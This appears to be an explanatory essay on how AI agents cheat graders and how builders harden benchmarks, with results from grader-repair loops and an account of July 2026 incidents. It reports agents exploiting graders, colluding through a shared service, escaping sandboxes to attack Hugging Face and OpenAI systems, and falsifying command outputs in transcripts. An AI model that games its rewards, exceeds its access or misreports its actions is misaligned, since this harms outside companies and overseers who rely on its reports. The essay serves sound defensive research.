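A fixer can accidentally block honest solutions along with the attacks. In the June experiments on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues tested repairs only against the reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard method of loading custom GPU code, which the task's instructions showed, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that method. On the task the researchers examined, the final grader rejected every attack and every honest attempt. After they had the fixer relax two of the defences, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed and the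 attacks still failed.

The October version puts each repair through three checks. In the first, a patch review, a model compares the task before and after the repair. The model blocks any repair that removes or weakens a real test without an adequate replacement, hides the tests, or demands more precise answers than the benchmark does. This keeps the fixer from changing what counts as finishing the task.

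The second check replays saved honest solutions, including usable reference solutions and earlier successful attempts by weaker models. The repaired grader must accept all of them.

For the third check, a model attempts the task from the original instructions, without seeing the grader's source or the reference solution. This can reveal a valid approach that none of the saved solutions used. If the attempt passes, its solution is saved for later replays. When a repair fails any check, the fixer is told why and can try again.

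The fresh attempt caught a mistake the fixer had made in a task to write a command-line program that classifies images. The fixer had shortened the list of files copied into the grading container, and all 11 saved solutions still passed. The new solution failed because it depended on an extra file that was no longer on the list. The fixer put the file back and kept its new defences.

Zeng and colleagues measured what the checks contribute by removing them. Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal-Bench was 91.2% with the full loop, 87.6% with only the replays removed, and 71.2% with all three checks removed. Removing only the patch review or only the fresh attempt didn't lower the rate, so the checks probably overlap.

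### Results on Terminal-Bench

The main experiment used 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, attacked and repaired the graders inside the loop. Stronger models then attacked the finished graders to test whether today's models can prepare graders for more capable ones.

The table gives the results for Opus 5, which made three attempts per task in each condition. For the three attack columns, the researchers told it to cheat. "No extra information" means it saw only the task and its working environment.

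| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks: no extra information | Attacks: given published methods | Attacks: given the grader's source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Grader separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separated, then the full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separating the grader from the agent more than halved the success rate of attackers with no extra information, but barely affected those who could read the grader's source code. Separation stops an agent from changing the grader directly, but an attacker who knows exactly what the tests check can still submit files that pass them without doing the task, or code that interferes with grading when the grader runs it.

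After separation, attackers given published methods did worse than attackers given nothing. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such methods lose their value as the environment changes, much as an old cheat may stop working after a game update.

The loop improved on separation in every attack column but lowered honest success by about three percentage points. After the loop, Opus 5 still hacked 71.6% of the tasks with the source and 17.6% with no extra information, counting a task as hacked if any of the three attempts succeeded.

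These figures don't show how vulnerable Terminal-Bench is as a whole, because the researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack. The comparison between rows is more useful. Two other attackers with no extra information showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 43.5% to 7.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 23.2% to 8.2%.

Results differed on other benchmarks. On 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5's success rate without extra information fell from 93.1% to zero, but it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with the source. On 155 automatically generated tasks from the SETA collection, its success rate without extra information fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, while its honest success rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%.

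### One repair or many

It takes less work to collect a batch of attacks and repair the grader once against all of them. Zeng and colleagues tried this on the same Terminal-Bench tasks, collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task before making a single repair, both with and without the checks on honest solutions.

| Method | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks: no extra information | Attacks: given the grader's source |
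| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Single repair, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

A single repair can't respond to attacks that become possible or necessary only after it is made. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy software library. The single repair and the loop both added tests that the agent couldn't replace, but the single repair left its tests dependent on a comparison function that the agent's code could disable. The loop's hacker exploited this weakness and then defeated the fixer's replacement function too, so the fixer built the comparisons directly into the tests. Given the source, Opus 5 succeeded in all three attacks on the version repaired once and in none of its attacks on the loop's final version.

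The loop also cost more to run, with recorded model costs averaging $1.45 a task, compared with $0.24 for the single repair. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra computing rather than from repeating the cycle. Both figures omit some calls to the models that judged attacks and reviewed repairs.

Most of the benefit came early. The success rate of attackers with the source fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, and to 63.1% over the remaining 13. The rate for attackers with no extra information was 13.1% after five rounds and 12.1% after 15. A builder worried mainly about attackers who can't see the source could stop after about five rounds.

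### Flaws that need a redesign

BenchJack, the system that found exploits for all ten benchmarks in its audit, can also work in a loop where a coding agent patches the benchmark after each exploit and BenchJack attacks again. Wang and colleagues first tried one round of patches on all ten. Almost every original exploit stopped working, but on most benchmarks BenchJack found another that worked nearly as well.

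| Benchmark | Tasks BenchJack could hack after one round of patches |
| --- | --- |
| WebArena | 6% |
| OSWorld | 8% |
| AgentBench | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23% |
| NetArena | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 95% |
| MLE-Bench | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% |

The researchers continued with the first four. Within three rounds, the share of hackable tasks was under 10% on each, and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

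These results are less secure than they look because the same system found the flaws and tested the patches, whereas Zeng and colleagues used stronger attackers for the final test. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often honest agents succeed on the patched benchmarks. One OSWorld patch automatically gives a zero on tasks whose expected answers come from the machine the agent controls, which stops cheating on those tasks but also prevents honest agents from passing them.

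In the other six benchmarks, most of the remaining flaws came from the basic design, and Wang and colleagues call them "design choices to be undone". The best predictor of whether patches held was whether the grader's data came from a user account, process or container separate from the agent's.

Terminal-Bench's patch, for example, put secret random markers around the test output so that the harness could recognise genuine results. But the agent still had full control of the container where the tests ran, so it could replace the program that ran them, and the false results appeared between the genuine markers. SkillsBench's patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so BenchJack made its files larger.

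MLE-Bench's patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, but BenchJack could still recover most of them from public copies of the data. To fix this, the builder would have to change the data so that nobody could match the test items to the public copies, since moving the grader again wouldn't help.

Zeng and colleagues' experiments support the case for redesign. When they ran their loop without first separating the grader, attackers using published methods still succeeded in 82.0% of attempts after 15 rounds, compared with 5.2% with separation. Their software separates the grader automatically, so a builder doesn't have to choose between redesigning and patching. Separation removes a large group of attacks, and the loop can then work on the tests themselves.

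Some graders cannot be repaired by changing their tests. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover its contents. Zhong and colleagues point out that an ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result inside the task's container. Tests therefore cannot distinguish the two without access to the underlying disk.

### Keeping the grader's code secret

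After the full loop, Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of attempts with no extra information and 63.1% with the grader's source. Hiding the source therefore protects the grader, at least against an attacker limited to three attempts.

The gap was 29 percentage points on the original tasks and 66 after separation. On the original tasks, an agent could often take over the grading without knowing what the tests checked. With a separate grader, the agent had to get past the tests using only the files it submitted, so knowing the tests mattered more.

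In the June experiments, reading the grader's source code helped hackers find an attack on KernelBench, which scores a program by comparing its speed with that of a reference program. They realised that they could raise the score by slowing the reference program down, and did so twice on one task. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro never found this method in 49 attempts on the same task without the source code, although it could in principle have worked it out.

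But a grader's code is hard to keep secret. Many benchmarks publish theirs, and an agent may find a copy in its environment. In training, the model also receives a score for every attempt, so it may learn what a hidden grader accepts without reading the code. Riot can delay a ban to avoid giving cheat makers useful feedback, but reinforcement learning depends on feedback to the model.

A design can also rely less on secrecy. SplitBench, for example, still rejected most attacks from a model that had the grading code but not the expected answers.

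A builder who hides the source code from the agents under test should still show it to the hacker in the loop. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code from the hacker, Opus 5 later succeeded in 25.8% of attacks made with no extra information, about twice the rate after the full loop. A weak hacker that can read the code finds flaws it would otherwise miss, and repairing them also stops stronger attackers that have never seen the code.

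## Where the comparison with games fails

A game company has to run its anti-cheat software on a customer's computer. Riot needs a kernel driver because it can't inspect a player's PC from outside. The operator of an agent environment owns or rents the machines on both sides of the boundary. That removes the main reason for kernel-level anti-cheat, because the operator can inspect the agent's sandbox from outside, stop it, copy its disk and delete it.

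### One owner on both sides

The privacy problem largely disappears too. Easy Anti-Cheat collects hardware identifiers from honest players, but a sandbox contains only what the operator put there and what the agent did with it. The exception is a task that uses real people's data, such as a copy of someone's mailbox.

An operator can often read an agent's reasoning as well, whereas a game operator has no record of what a player was thinking before cheating. Many models write out a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before acting. OpenAI reviewed these texts after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and found that the models were very open about trying to deceive the grader.

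But the owner of the machines may not be watching them closely. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and said it didn't need to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test carried out the break-in. OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. It estimates that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate with the benefit of hindsight.

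Because the operator owns the computer the agent runs on, the attacker also starts inside the operator's network. A player reaches a game server from outside, through one narrow connection, but an agent's computer may share a network with the operator's other computers. If the agent escapes the sandbox, it may already be past the outer defences.

### More time for both sides

A game server that updates 128 times a second has less than 8 milliseconds for each update. Most of the compromises in game security come from that limit, including the tolerance for late messages and the early release of opponents' positions. A grader can take minutes, so it can use precautions that would be too slow for a game server. SplitBench, for example, starts a fresh container for each group of tests.

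In training, slow grading costs money, but the operator can spread the work across many machines. Suppose a safer grader adds 30 seconds to each of 100,000 attempts. That adds about 833 hours of computing, or 50 minutes if 1,000 machines share it. A game company can't reduce network delay this way, because adding servers in the same place doesn't make messages reach players sooner.

An agent also has more time than a cheater, who has to act before the match ends. It may work for hours and can spend much of that time exploring its environment.

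### Programs instead of key presses

A game server can check a player's input completely because few inputs are possible. If a game uses 12 buttons, each either pressed or not, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible inputs in any update, and the rules can cover all of them. A coding agent, however, submits a program, and even a small function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs (about 18 billion billion), so a grader can test only a sample of them.

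A program can also change how it is graded when the grader runs it, whereas a key press can't change the rules of the game that receives it. Houlamy and colleagues point out that an agent's work can interfere with the tests, with any program or file the tests depend on, and with the results the tests send back. Agents have already exploited all of these. In one experiment with contradictory tests, some agents changed what "equal" meant in their code so that the tests treated wrong answers as equal to the right ones.

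An agent also needs more connections than a game client, which mainly has to reach the game's servers. A coding agent may have to install software, query a database or search the web. Each connection is another possible way across the boundary, and the operator often can't remove it without making the task impossible.

### Rules and intentions

In chess, checkmate is by definition a win, so a server that applies the rules correctly can't name the wrong winner. The tests for a programming task, however, only approximate what the customer wanted. Game developers sometimes discover that their rules allow something they never intended, as with Pritchard's farm. They can then change the rules, and the new rules define the game, but changing a test doesn't change what the customer wanted.

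The attacks on SplitBench show how much test quality matters once the grader itself is secure. No attack succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench's design, but 47 of the 307 that ran to the end, about 15%, passed because the tests were weak. In the token-counting task, the attacker's file contained millions of numbers, and the Oracle correctly found the expected one among them. Better isolation would have made no difference, because the test only checked that the expected number appeared somewhere in the file.

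These tests lacked what Zheng and colleagues call semantic adequacy, which their formal model records but doesn't enforce. Semantic adequacy is hard for software to judge because the same action, such as opening a web page, can be honest research in one task and copying the answers in another.

OpenAI found a harder case in its training records. An agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a simulated social media site, which gave it no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser had administrator rights. It used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward.

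Checking the final state, as Anthropic recommends for flight bookings, wouldn't have caught this, because the post did show the right time. The agent had followed the instruction literally, but in a way the task's author almost certainly didn't want. OpenAI acknowledges that the line between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts is difficult to draw in training, since people sometimes want a capable agent to find an unexpected one.

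### The July 2026 incidents

ExploitGym is a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each one, the agent must turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack, then retrieve a secret flag to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service that many agents shared.

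Agents had been misusing that service for months. In May, during training, agents that lacked a file they needed left notes there asking other agents for it. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service, and by 4 July their activity had knocked it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages and a new route to the internet.

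METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks, and some of the others passed parts of their work to other agents.

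About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they used passwords and access keys exposed on the internet, along with flaws in the company's systems, to run commands on its production servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

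OpenAI says the agents' motive was to find solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any of their tasks. But based on the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way.

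The agents attacked another company largely to get round that check, but OpenAI hadn't implemented it, so they could have just submitted their flags. METR's account has the advantage of drawing on the agents' recorded reasoning, though METR delegated much of the reading to AI models that it describes as often unreliable. Both motives may have been present, in different agents or at different times.

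The evidence for keeping a grader secret is mixed. Hiding the source code made attacks on hardened Terminal-Bench tasks much less successful, but in ExploitGym, uncertainty about the scorer gave agents a reason to look for it.

The agents also tried to falsify their records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command while a different one ran. The cases METR saw were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas METR reports false outputs in the transcripts themselves. Both may be true, because an intact log can accurately record a false answer from a tool the agent has taken over. A game server avoids this problem when it calculates a player's position itself and records the result.

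On 19 July, agents in other runs attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI treats this as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and METR didn't investigate it. The agents gained administrator control over a group of computers, and one took over the connections to a test target that other agents were using. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI account in which five agents built on earlier agents' work, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The agents had reached the equivalent of the game operator's servers, which most of the cheats in the earlier sections leave alone.

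### A different kind of opponent

Account and hardware bans discourage cheating in games, but a penalty works only on someone with something to lose. An agent with an impossible task has little to lose because it will fail anyway. METR found that agents on the message board volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might produce information for the rest. Some sought out agents with little of their working budget left and pressed them to take part.

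ExploitGym had many such tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Developers value that persistence because it helps with difficult honest work, which would suffer if they removed it.

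Training produces some of this behaviour without anyone intending it. In another case from OpenAI's records, an agent had to recreate a software library. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and see the outputs, but wasn't supposed to see the code. It found a flaw that let it write files where the hidden copy was stored, used this to read the code, and submitted an exact copy of it. The submission earned a reward, so training strengthened the behaviour that led to it.

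When one player wins with a cheat, the other players don't automatically learn to use it. But copies of a model share the same weights, so a training update may make every later copy more likely to use a cheat that worked in one attempt.

### After the cheating

A cheater in *Valorant* can spoil a match for nine other people, but the next match starts from a clean state. A false reward in training changes the model, and resetting the environment doesn't undo that.

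For example, OpenAI rebuilt the package service and removed the old one, along with its messages, but some of the agents using the new service came from a model trained while the old message board existed. They found another way to leave messages and built a new board. OpenAI also found that agents had learned in training to communicate through channels not meant for communication. It thinks this habit probably came from legitimate training with a collaboration tool, where working with other agents was the right thing to do.

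OpenAI's review of past runs found that cheating increased over the training that contributed to the incident. In one run, agents also probed their surroundings more as training went on. Their overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

These records are evidence that a rewarded habit can spread to new settings, but they are weaker evidence that cheating on tasks makes a model behave badly in general, for example towards its users. OpenAI had no matching run in which cheating went unrewarded. The model was also becoming more capable and persistent, which may explain part of the increase.

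A training operator still has good reason to tolerate less cheating than a game company does. Riot can run a popular game with a few cheaters in it, but in the experiments on penalties and screening, cheating that began in fewer than one attempt in a thousand spread to most attempts when training had no defence against it.

### Instructions and training

A game company can punish players who break its rules but can't retrain them, whereas the operator of an agent environment can often retrain the agent, or at least choose its instructions. Some researchers and developers therefore put more weight on making agents less inclined to cheat, which doesn't require finding every flaw first.

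Roth and colleagues tested instructions on five models and three puzzles, with both a hidden solution and a rule bug available. One set of prompts gave only the rules, a second told the model to follow them strictly, and a third explicitly prohibited hacking. The rate of hacking fell at each step, consistently across the models, but some hacking continued even under the explicit prohibition. Putting pressure on a model by telling it that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under greater pressure.

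OpenAI reports a much larger effect. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, agents attacked infrastructure outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's coding product instead of the simpler prompts the company uses for research models. The experiments changed the harness and the instructions together, so they don't show which caused the drop.

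A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but operators run enormous numbers of agents. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still have taken part. Having far fewer agents to work together might have been enough to stop the attack, though a single agent started the main message board.

Training may be able to reduce cheating more than instructions do. OpenAI plans to reward honesty about what a model has done and to discourage grader exploitation throughout reinforcement learning. The low cheating rates of some recent models suggest that developers can make progress this way, although penalties based on imperfect monitors have sometimes taught models to exploit those monitors. A better boundary keeps false rewards from undoing this training, and the training in turn reduces cheating in some of the cases where the tests are weak.

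### Environments with planted weaknesses

An operator who relies on a model's inclination not to cheat needs to measure that inclination. A perfectly secure environment is poorly suited to this because cheating can't succeed there, so a model that would cheat may get the same score as one that wouldn't.

This is Roth and colleagues' reason for building environments with deliberate flaws. For each planted flaw, a function h looks at what the agent could see and what it did:

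h(observation, action) = 1 if the action uses the flaw, and 0 otherwise

A run counts as hacked if the function returns 1 for any action in any of its games. No person or AI judge has to interpret the transcript, so the results avoid most of the disputes that come with judging cheating afterwards. But the function can only detect the planted flaws, so an agent that discovers a different one is not counted.

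The approach also lets researchers change one condition at a time. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in *Wordle* or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. In most combinations of model and puzzle, the hacking rate rose with each step. Thaman also found more cheating on hard tasks, but those tasks differed from the standard ones in several ways.

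In another experiment, three models each played 20 runs of ten *Wordle* games, with memory of the earlier games in each run. They often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but a model that had opened it once almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the model now knew where the answer was. Either way, a test that stops after one game may miss behaviour that appears in longer work.

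A single test can't measure a model's general inclination to exploit flaws. o3 opened the hidden solution in 29% of runs but never read its opponent's instructions, while GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% of runs and read its opponent's instructions in 60%. Operators would need to test models with a range of planted flaws, including some like those in their own environments.

They would also need to keep these environments separate from ordinary training. If an agent earned a reward by using a planted flaw and the training software then updated its weights, the agent would learn the behaviour the test was meant to measure. The operator can avoid this by leaving the weights unchanged, as in any benchmark, or by giving no reward for a run that uses the flaw. The agent must also be unable to escape the test environment. Agents given ExploitGym's impossible tasks faced much the same choice between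 failing honestly and cheating, but the choice arose by accident and the sandbox didn't contain them.
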